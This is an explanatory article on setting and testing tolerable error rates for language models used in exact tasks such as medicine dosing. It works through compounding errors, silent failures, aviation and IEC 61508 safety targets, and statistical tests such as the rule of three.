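# Using AI Models for Tasks That Demand Exact Correctness: Setting, Testing and Meeting Reliability Thresholds

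## Tasks with exact answers and models that are usually right

People use language models to write software, do arithmetic, draft legal filings and answer medical questions. Much of this work tolerates some looseness. A summary, for example, can be slightly worse and still be useful. An exact task, however, has an answer that is right or wrong by a fixed rule or record, with no credit for being close. A dose ten times too high is wrong, even if the only mistake is a misplaced decimal point. Language models get most exact tasks right, but the few they get wrong make them hard to use for such work.

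### Exact work and judgement

Most real tasks combine judgment with steps that have only one right answer. Competent doctors can disagree about which drug to give a feverish child. But once a doctor has settled on 15 mg per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 12 kg, the only correct dose is 180 mg.

| Field | An exact task | The judgement around it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year (2000 was, 1900 was not) | Decide what the program should do for its users |
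| Calculation | Work out 17.5% tax on a bill of £2,360 (£413) | Decide whether the payment is taxable |
| Legal citation | Confirm that *Brown v. Board of Education* begins at page 483 of volume 347 of the *United States Reports* | Decide whether the case supports the argument |
| Medicine dosing | Multiply 15 mg/kg by 12 kg (180 mg) | Choose the drug |

The fixed rule can allow a range of answers. A hospital that lets nurses round doses to the nearest 10 mg has changed the rule, but every answer is still either right or wrong under the new one.

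When an answer needs both judgement and arithmetic, a language model usually gives them in one fluent paragraph without marking where one stops and the other starts. A reader who checks whether the advice is sensible may never redo the arithmetic.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the token drawn is an end marker. Asked for 15 times 12, a good model puts nearly all the probability on "180" and a little on other numbers. No step in this process checks the result against the rules of arithmetic. Many recent models write out intermediate working before they answer, which helps a great deal, but they generate that working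 by the same process.

A model has a success rate at arithmetic, which may be very high for short sums and lower for long ones, whereas a pocket calculator either can multiply or cannot. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that any model giving every string of text some probability will sometimes produce false ones. This is a weak claim, because "sometimes" could mean once in a trillion answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the error rate is higher than it need be because training and the usual tests both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

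Developers can set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. This removes only the random sampling, so a model that puts most of its probability on a wrong number will then give that number nearly every time. The output can still vary between runs because tiny rounding differences, which vary with the load on a shared server, can change which token is chosen.

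Nobody can list a model's errors in advance, because no programmer wrote the rule that fails and there is no faulty line of code to find. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, for example, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 digest, a 32-character fingerprint of a text, by hand. Its typical arithmetic error was to reach the correct sum and then subtract the wrong multiple of 2³² from it. It often, but not always, caught this error in its own working. The wording of a task may also trigger errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions without changing their meaning and found that many models then did worse.

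### The Pentium division bug

Computers made rare errors long before today's AI models. In October 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that three computers with Intel's new Pentium processor gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, while older machines gave the right one. The Pentium did long division by looking up each digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries, and five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), whose author read the table from the chip under a microscope, traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in defining the table, which left out those five entries and 11 others that did no harm.

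The fault caused errors extremely rarely. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap) reports Intel's estimate of about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers (1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰). IBM's estimate was closer to one in 100 million, but it ignored how often people divide by whole numbers, which cannot directly trigger the bug. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. The outcry forced it to offer replacements to all customers, which cost $475 million.

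Once engineers had found the Pentium's division fault, they could describe it more completely than anyone can describe a language model's faults. In *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, Edelman (1997) proved that a divisor is at risk only if its binary form has six ones in a row in positions 5 to 10, and that for two numbers between 1 and 2 the error never exceeds 0.00005. Anyone could test a machine by typing (4195835 / 3145727) × 3145727 into a spreadsheet. A sound processor returned 4195835 and a faulty one 4195579. Software makers worked around the bug by having their programs check each divisor and, if it was at risk, multiply both numbers by 7/8 before dividing, which slowed the work by less than 5%.

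The blog post *An AI Odyssey, Part 1* also contrasts the Pentium's failures, which were precisely definable, with a model's, which are probabilistic and much harder to bound. The contrast holds, but the exact description of the Pentium's failures came afterwards. Edelman calls the bug an easy mistake to make and difficult to catch, and Intel's own testers found it only when the chip was already on sale. The engineer's essay *Five Nine Problems* describes a smaller case, in which code that failed on one input in 65,536 passed code review and limited random testing, then went wrong within an hour of going into service.

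Conventional programs also contain errors that nobody has identified, but each error has a fixed place in the code. Once an engineer finds it, one repair corrects the program for every input that shares the cause. When a model gives a wrong dose, however, its developer learns that this prompt can fail and very little about which others will.

### Silent errors and the single case

Gwennap found the Pentium bug most worrying because nothing except the wrong result itself showed that anything had gone wrong. This kind of error is called a silent error. Many ordinary failures are obvious, as when a program crashes or a database reports that it has no such record. A model asked for a legal case that does not exist may instead produce a plausible name, court, volume and page, all in the correct format.

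Pai and Xian's logs show both obvious and silent failures. Of 105 runs through one provider, 71 looped or stopped without giving a digest, which anyone watching would have noticed. The other 34 each returned 32 characters. Of these outputs, 21 were correct and 13 were wrong, and a user could have told them apart only by comparing them with the true digest.

Silent errors make average accuracy a poor guide to a single case. Suppose two systems each get 99% of doses right. The first fails only for babies under 3 kg, so the hospital can send those orders to a pharmacist and rely on the system for the rest. The second fails at random, so a nurse can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. An accurate system is dependable on a single case only if its errors fall in known types of cases or it warns users when an answer is doubtful.

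Rabanser and colleagues compared changes in accuracy and reliability across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but their combined reliability score rose only a little. That score covers consistency (how far a system gives the same result when it repeats a task), tolerance of faults and rewording, and how well stated confidence matches results. In the customer-service tasks, every model's most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is an error on a task with an exact answer.

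The evidence comes from only two sets of tasks, neither of which involves medicine or law. Still, it is hard to dispute the conclusion that a system which succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when someone reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

### Why small error rates grow

Longer tasks make matters worse. If a task is a chain of n steps, each right with probability p, and if errors are independent and never corrected, the whole chain succeeds with probability

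pⁿ

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting all 100 steps of a chain right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To get the whole chain right 99% of the time, it must get each step right 99.99% of the time, which allows one error in 10,000 steps instead of one in 100.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same formula, a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. A model that gets each step right with probability p can finish a chain of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point, barely visible on an ordinary test, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

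Both assumptions behind the formula can fail, and Sinha and colleagues tested them with a deliberately repetitive task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model that answered without written working had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

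This was partly because models made more errors when the record of earlier turns contained errors. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in that record, the less accurate later turns became. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every answer in the record was wrong. The best of them, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% of its totals correct. By the formula, that is about 99.99% accuracy per step, though up to one total in five was still wrong.

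Pai and Xian's digest needs 196 dependent steps, so a success rate of 99% per step predicts a correct digest about 14% of the time. Of the 34 runs that finished, 21 (62%) produced a correct digest. This is consistent with the formula, since a success rate of about 99.75% per step would produce the same result. The 62% also leaves out the 71 runs that never finished.

Self-correction changes the calculation more directly, by raising each step's effective success rate from p to p + (1 − p)r, where r is the share of errors the system repairs before they do any damage. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later recovered about 19% of its erroneous steps on long tasks that involve calling other software. In the example above, a 19% repair rate would raise the 100-step chain's chance of success from 37% to about 44%. Reaching 99% would require repairing 99% of errors. Larger models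 presumably do better than Qwen3-8B, but Sinha and colleagues found that simply telling a model to verify its own answers did not fully stop errors from leading to more errors.

Whether a model corrects its own error depends largely on whether something signals the error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit error messages, though often after long trial and error. They did worse where no message prompted them, and left out steps they had read about earlier. Self-correction is therefore most likely to miss silent errors, and later steps can build on them. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classified models' failures in long data analyses and found that 52% to 69% of them, depending on the model, came from the length of the work. The largest group of these were turns that were correct in themselves but built on a wrong result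 from an earlier turn.

Correction from outside the chain can do far more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, in a version that takes more than a million moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a model and drew answers until one answer led by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, the vote comes out right with probability

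pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, a lead of two votes cuts the error to about one in 9,800, which is almost exactly what the 100-step chain needs. The method made every move correctly. It relies on the task splitting into small, well-defined steps and on the right answer being the most likely one at each step. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more votes make it more likely to win.

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do and how often the current process makes errors. Developers have three main ways to lower a system's error rate. In tool offloading, the model passes the exact step to a conventional program, such as a calculator or a database. In checking, a lookup, a test, a second model or a person can reject an answer before it is used. In abstention, the system can decline to answer, and it usually hands the case to a person.

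## Setting a tolerable error rate

A tolerable error rate is the highest share of wrong answers that the people responsible for a use will accept. It depends more on the use than on the model. Suppose a service uses a language model to compute 100,000 weight-based medicine doses a year for a group of hospitals. The model reads each order and returns a dose, and a nurse looks at the dose before giving it.

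### From tolerated harm to a rate

The hospitals first define an error as any answer that differs from the dose that follows from the prescription, the patient's weight and the rounding rule. A right number with the wrong unit is also an error. If the service declines to answer, no patient gets a wrong dose, but someone has to calculate the dose by hand, so the hospitals count those cases separately.

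They then grade errors by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on the safety of airliner systems, has five grades, from no effect on safety up to "catastrophic" (two or more people die). The hospitals grade each error by what it would do if the patient received the dose, because a later step allows for the errors that nurses stop. Suppose pharmacists review a sample of the service's wrong answers and judge that one in ten would do serious harm. That share applies only to this system, because a model that misplaces decimal points does more harm per error than one that rounds badly, even if both are wrong equally often.

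Separate grades are safer than one weighted average. Rabanser and colleagues weighted rule violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. But they kept the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

The number of cases depends on which hospitals are included. This group of hospitals has 100,000 a year. If the developer sells the service to ten such groups, a national regulator oversees a million, and an error rate that causes one serious harm a year in each group causes ten across the country. The FAA counts across all aircraft of a type, and calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if nobody expects it to happen during their total operational life.

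The hospitals also estimate what share of the seriously wrong doses someone will stop in time, which here is 80%. Finally, they decide how much harm to accept. Measurement can inform that decision but cannot make it for them. Suppose they will tolerate one serious harm a year. The rate is then

rate = H / (N × s × (1 − d))

where H is the number of serious harms they tolerate a year, N the number of cases a year, s the share of wrong answers that would do serious harm if used, and d the share of those that later checks catch. For the dosing service this gives

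1 / (100,000 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

At that rate the service gets 50 doses a year wrong. Five of those would do serious harm if given. Nurses stop four of the five, and the other reaches a patient.

The one harm a year is an average. If errors occur independently, the hospitals have a 37% chance of a year with no serious harm and a 26% chance of a year with two or more. For a 95% chance of a year with none, they would have to set H at about 0.05, which would lower the rate to 1 in 40,000.

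Lesser harms need their own calculation. Suppose another three in ten wrong doses would do moderate harm, nurses stop 80% of these too, and the hospitals will accept 20 such harms a year. The tolerable error rate for moderate harm is then 1 in 300. The service must meet the stricter of the two rates, which is still 1 in 2,000.

### When checks catch less than expected

Of the four inputs, d is probably the most harmful to get wrong. The rate depends on the share of errors that checks miss, so a small overestimate of a high catch rate has a large effect. The table shows what happens if nurses catch 80% of seriously wrong doses but the hospitals believe they catch more.

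| Share the hospitals think nurses catch | Rate they set | Serious harms a year in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 in 500 | 4 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 20 |

The catch rate can also fall after the service starts. If nurses come to trust the service and stop only half of the seriously wrong doses, serious harms rise from 1 to 2.5 a year, even though the model's error rate hasn't changed. If the hospitals drop the nurse's check, the service's error rate has to be five times lower, at one in 10,000, to keep serious harms at 1 a year.

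A second check helps less than it seems to if it misses the same errors as the first. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%, and the hospitals could relax the rate to 1 in 400. If the second check catches nothing new, that relaxed rate would cause five serious harms a year. Under the version in IEC (1997) of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, engineers who want to treat two protections as independent must normally show that they work in different ways, use different technology, and share no parts or test procedures whose failure could disable both. Two nurses who read a patient's weight off the same screen would not meet this requirement, because a wrong weight on the screen would mislead them both.

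In aviation, the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. Manufacturers who rely on pilots to correct a fault must instead show that the system gives a warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. They may then assume that the pilots succeed. A silent error would fail the first test, since a wrong dose looks just like a right one. The hospitals therefore have no good reason to assume a high d until they measure it, for example by inserting known wrong doses into a simulated shift.

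### Four standards for acceptable harm

The formula requires a value for H but does not include a way to choose it. People who argue about whether a system is good enough often rely on different standards, four of which are common.

The strictest standard allows no errors. H is then zero, so the tolerable rate is zero too, and no language model can guarantee that. In practice, the standard becomes a design rule that a model may read, draft or suggest but never produce the final output. The case for this rule is strongest where a conventional program can do the exact step, such as calculating a dose, because any errors the model adds there are avoidable. Aviation has a similar rule alongside its numerical limits. With narrow exceptions, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

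The rule removes one source of error but leaves others. A calculator will multiply by a weight that the model misread, and the pharmacists who would otherwise do the work make mistakes too. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"* that nobody can eliminate the risk of an activity without stopping it.

A more common standard is that the system must do at least as well as the human baseline, the measured error rate of the people or process it would replace. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card for British defence projects, treats this as a minimum for any AI system that replaces people or an established method. Its appeal is that the change should leave people no worse off on average, and that patients can understand the standard without statistics. The main objection is that equal error rates do not guarantee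 equal harm, and the human rate is often unknown.

Others would choose whichever option has the least expected harm, counting the harm of not using the system. Suppose pharmacists' dosing mistakes cause three serious harms a year and waiting for a pharmacist causes two more. A system that causes four but ends the wait fails the human baseline of three, yet it reduces the total from five to four. Least expected harm is the only one of the four standards that always counts the patients whom delay would hurt. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* raises the main objection to such standards, which is that they put no upper limit on the risk to any one person. A system could reduce total harm while concentrating what remains on newborns.

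The fourth standard is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. It is used throughout British safety law, and its classic definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Those who create a risk must keep reducing it until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This is more demanding than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Say a second check on doses would cost £60,000 a year and prevent one serious harm every two years, or £120,000 per harm. If the hospitals value the prevention of a serious harm at £100,000, the check fails the ordinary test. ALARP would probably still require it, because a cost 20% above the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

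ALARP is valuable because it requires improvement even after a system has met its target. A hospital that could cheaply reduce its errors from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 has to do so. But HSE concedes there is no simple formula for applying it. Inspectors usually compare a firm's precautions with established good practice, which may not exist for a new technology.

HSE combines these standards. It treats risks above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Below that limit it applies ALARP, and below a second, much lower limit it does not usually ask for further reductions. For the risk of death, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The lower limit is one in a million a year for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines and drew them up for work activities,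 not medical treatment.

Even so, they are a useful check on the dosing example. Suppose the 100,000 doses go to 20,000 patients and one in ten of the serious harms is fatal. The average patient, who receives five doses, then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying from a wrong dose that year, well below the upper limit. A child who receives 100 doses has a 1 in 10,000 chance, equal to the limit. So the hospitals' total of one serious harm a year could be acceptable overall but still too high for the patients who receive the most doses.

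### Problems with the human baseline

Developers and buyers often start by comparing a tool with human performance, but few have measured the human error rate, so most can't tell which is better. *How accurate is accurate enough?* (Elmore, 2024) describes a company that built an AI audit tool with 90% accuracy but could not get its managers to approve it. When Elmore asked how accurate the human auditors were, the presenters had no clear answer. Elmore, who works for a technology consultancy, sees a double standard in this and in the cool reception of a database tool that was right 82% of the time. That criticism may be fair, but Elmore gives no figures to support the claim that people doing the database work make errors at least as often as the tool.

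A rough estimate of the human error rate is a poor substitute for measuring it. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) starts from about one death per 100 million miles on US roads and supposes that drivers make 100 decisions a mile, which gives one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. A commenter objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, since they can correct most bad ones with another decision. With one such decision a mile, the estimated error rate is one in 100 million, a hundred times higher. Although the number of deaths is well established, the error rate depends almost entirely on a guess about what counts as a decision.

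A human baseline also depends on which humans it includes. The same commenter wanted self-driving cars to match a rested, attentive driver. Another replied that the right comparison is with the average of the drivers the cars would replace. The reply seems correct for anyone deciding whether to switch. For doses, the baseline should include tired doctors at the end of a night shift, if they do the calculations now, but not doctors whose work the service will never take over.

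Human safety records also reflect the safeguards around people. Several of alyssavance's commenters noted that road engineers design for drivers' mistakes and that whole jobs have evolved around the errors people tend to make. Those safeguards may not work as well on a machine's errors. Suppose the doctors and the dosing service both get 1 dose in 2,000 wrong, and one in ten of those errors is serious. Nurses who know the doctors' usual mistakes stop 80% of the serious ones, but they stop only 50% of the service's because those look unfamiliar. The doctors then cause one serious harm a year and the service causes 2.5, even though their error rates are identical. A fair comparison should therefore count the harm that reaches patients.

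Human errors are usually scattered, because different people get different things wrong on different days. One model can repeat the same error everywhere. Suppose the service gets all 50 of a year's orders for one rare drug wrong and every other dose right. Its overall error rate is exactly 1 in 2,000, which meets the target, but it fails every patient who needs that drug. The hospitals can guard against this by setting an error limit for each important group of drugs and patients, as well as an overall limit. Because the errors repeat, someone who looks for a pattern can also find it and warn every hospital at once.

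Responsibility can also be less clear when a model makes a mistake. A pharmacist who makes a serious mistake can explain it, retrain or lose a licence. When a model makes the same mistake, the developer, the hospital and the nurse who gave the dose may each blame the others. Clear responsibility matters even though the patient is equally hurt either way, because it gives someone a reason to prevent the next error and because the public cares about it for its own sake. HSE gives the example of domestic gas, which killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain in the late 1990s, below the level that people often regard as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action, because some of the deaths happened when landlords skipped simple safety checks to save money. A hospital that brought in a dosing model to save money and neglected to check it could expect a similar reaction, even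 if the model's error rate matched the pharmacists'.

### Targets from older safety engineering

Engineers have set numerical limits on dangerous failures for decades, and AI researchers sometimes borrow them. The best-known limits come from aviation, where the FAA ties the acceptable average probability of a failure per flight hour to its severity. The limit is about 1 in 100,000 for a "major" failure, which may injure people; 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" one, which may kill a few; and 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one.

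The last figure applies to each way in which an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, not to the aircraft as a whole. British regulators worked it out for Concorde in the 1960s, by much the same method as the dosing formula. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, so the limit for all systems together was one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. Rabanser and colleagues describe the result as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but the FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals. The FAA has kept them because aircraft designed under this system have proved acceptably safe.

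IEC 61508 covers equipment such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a target for either the probability that the equipment fails when called on or the probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
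| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures are easy to misquote. Rabanser and colleagues give level 4 as a probability below 10⁻⁵, but IEC makes 10⁻⁵ per demand the bottom of the level 4 band and the lowest target allowed for a single system. Choosing the right column matters even more. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, notes that the per-demand figures are for equipment that has to act no more than once a year. The dosing service handles about 11 orders an hour, so the hourly column applies, even though an error rate of 1 in 2,000 would fall within level 3 in the per-demand column. One serious harm a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is more than ten times too frequent even for level 1.

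A model's error limit should be a share of its answers rather than an hourly rate, because it can do harm each time it answers. Judged by the hourly column, a hospital with a tenth of the orders would look ten times safer, even though each dose carried the same risk. Hourly rates suit an aircraft or a reactor, which can fail at any time while it runs.

The older targets also deal mainly with parts that wear out or break at random, at rates engineers know from tests and service records. IEC accepts that only this kind of hardware failure can be predicted numerically, and relies on judgement and careful methods to prevent design faults. The FAA similarly limits its figures to "statistically controllable" hazards. For complex systems that cannot be tested exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined development process in which engineers set out every requirement and verify that the design meets it.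 A model's wrong dose is more like a design fault than a worn-out part, because the weakness is present from the start and causes an error when a certain kind of order arrives. Developers can still measure how often this happens, but the result holds only for the mix of orders they tested.

Finally, a target is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Aircraft engineers can calculate a failure rate of one in a billion by combining the known failure rates of separate parts, though the FAA does not accept that figure alone if experience shows that the failure can happen. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so its developer has to run it on real cases and count the errors. Confirming a rate of 1 in 2,000 this way takes thousands of cases, and confirming one in a billion takes billions.

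## Testing whether a system meets the rate

Suppose the hospitals run the dosing service on past orders and find no wrong doses. The strength of that evidence depends on how many orders they tried. A system that gets 1 dose in 100 wrong could easily get through 100 orders without a mistake, but has practically no chance of getting through 2,000.

### The rule of three

If a system gets a share p of cases wrong and its errors are independent, it gets through n cases without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the error rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

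(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent cases show no error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The hospitals therefore need about 6,000 error-free cases, or 22 days of orders, to show that the service meets its target of 1 error in 2,000.

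The true rate may be far below the limit. Drug researchers apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that the rule can make such effects look more common than they are.

The 95% is the chance that a system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 fails the test, so such a system would still pass one time in 20. If a developer submits 20 different versions that are all at that limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

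If one error occurs, the hospitals need the rate p at which n cases would produce zero or one error only 5% of the time. This rate is about 4.74/n, so they need about 9,500 cases. Before they start, they should decide how many errors to permit. If they plan for 6,000 cases and extend the test to 9,500 only when an error appears, a system at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

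Small tests also reject many good systems. In each row below, a system at exactly 1 in 2,000 has a 5% chance of passing.

| Errors permitted | Cases needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 4,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 15,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 33,900 | 77% | over 99% |

A service that makes half as many errors as the hospitals tolerate will fail the smallest test more than three-quarters of the time. A developer who expects their service to barely meet the target should run a larger test.

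### Rates too low to test

By the same rule, confirming an error rate of one in a billion takes three billion error-free cases, which is 30,000 years of the hospitals' orders. Two papers from the early 1990s made this argument about software in aircraft and other life-critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

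They also found that two possible shortcuts would take too long. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as engineers fix bugs. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have three separately written programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, the vote fails on about three inputs in a trillion. But testers would have to show that the programs don't fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system directly.

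Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for some time without failing. By their formula, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure, after a failure-free time t₀, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

It therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again. If the hospitals count orders instead of hours, then after 6,000 error-free orders, the chance that the next 100,000 will all be right is about 6%. Anyone who wants much more confidence than this must have had good grounds for it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's record could provide those grounds. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the next one has an 11/12 chance of meeting its target.

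Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that handles one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing. A developer can get through the tests quickly by running thousands of copies of a language model at once, but someone also has to establish the right answer to every case. If a conventional program can calculate the right doses for billions of real orders, the hospitals should use that program instead. A developer can also start from known doses and generate orders to match, but nobody knows how closely the invented orders resemble real ones.

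These arguments do not rule out testing for a rate of 1 in 2,000, or even 1 in 100,000, which needs 300,000 test cases. For much lower rates, a developer needs another kind of evidence, such as a proof that the program doing the exact step is correct.

### How an error-free test can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose the hospitals test only typed orders, but 5% of real orders are scans of handwriting, and the service gets 1 in 100 of those wrong. The handwritten orders alone then produce an overall error rate of 1 in 2,000, which is the most the hospitals allow, and the test includes none of them. The best way to get realistic cases is probably to run the service on live orders for a few weeks while pharmacists continue to calculate every dose and nobody uses the service's answers.

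The cases must also be independent. A developer who is short of real orders might take 300 and make 20 versions of each by changing the child's name and weight. If the service's errors depend mainly on the drug and the wording, those 6,000 cases provide little more evidence than the original 300, and an error-free result shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. If the hospitals instead run 1,200 orders five times each, they get 6,000 answers but have tested only 1,200 orders, so an error-free result shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 400.

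An overall result is weak evidence about rare groups. If newborns account for 2% of orders, a random sample of 6,000 will include about 120 for newborns. Finding no errors in those 120 shows only that the error rate for newborns is below 1 in 40. Showing that it is below 1 in 2,000 takes 6,000 newborn orders without an error, and these hospitals would need three years to receive that many. They could collect extra newborn orders from past records or other hospitals. Until they have enough, they could leave newborn orders to the pharmacists.

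Finally, a test result applies only to the system tested, including its prompt and the software around the model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one might be. Suppose a developer finds three errors in 6,000 cases, rewrites the prompt until all three come out right, and then reports no errors on the same 6,000. The developer has fixed the three known errors but needs to test the new prompt on new cases, because a prompt written to suit the original test reveals very little about how the system handles other cases.

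### Consistency and other measures of reliability

Repeated runs don't count as new cases, but they do measure consistency, one of four properties that Rabanser and colleagues examined in their study of 15 models. They defined twelve measures across the four properties.

| Property | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Across repeated runs: success or failure, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the cost and time |
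| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success rate; confidence on successes and on failures; a combined score for both |
| Safety | How many tasks involve a rule violation, and how severe the violations are |

To test robustness, they made tool calls fail at random with 20% probability and changed details such as date formats and field names. To test predictability, they asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task.

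Their measure of outcome consistency starts with p, the share of runs in which the system succeeds at a given task. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The formula treats success and failure alike, so a task that fails in all five runs also scores 1. A dosing service that always answers in grams when the order calls for milligrams would score 1 on those orders, even though every answer was wrong. With only five runs, chance also raises the score, since a system that succeeded at random on half its attempts would average 0.2, not 0. An early version of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation, so anyone who uses the measure should take it from the corrected version.

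Outcome consistency was low for every model, because models that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to approach a task. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed.

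Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better. But on the general-assistant tasks, newer models were not noticeably better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and some of the most recent were worse. A hospital that wants to send only the doubtful doses to a pharmacist needs the wrong doses to get lower confidence. If a model reports 95% confidence for every dose and is right 95% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't show which doses are wrong.

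Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used only one agent program (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) for each set of tasks, and another might produce different results. They used a language model to judge rule violations. Their choice of measures and weights is partly subjective. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make the models look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy. The newest models they tested came out in April and May 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

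They also answer the objection that a sufficiently accurate system must be reliable. They accept this for a system that is always right, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. For a service that already meets a rate of 1 in 2,000, the objection is largely right about consistency. Even if the service's errors were spread evenly over all orders, its true consistency could not fall below 0.998. At such low error rates, repeated runs are more useful for diagnosing errors than for measuring consistency. If the system gets the dose for an order wrong in all 20 runs, something about that order causes the error, and the developer can look for similar orders. If it gets the dose wrong in only one of the 20, a vote among several runs would probably correct it.

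The study uses its two sets of tasks to compare models, and neither set is large enough to confirm a low error rate. A perfect result on the 165 general-assistant tasks would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 55, and a perfect result on the 26 customer-service tasks would show only that it is below about 1 in 9.

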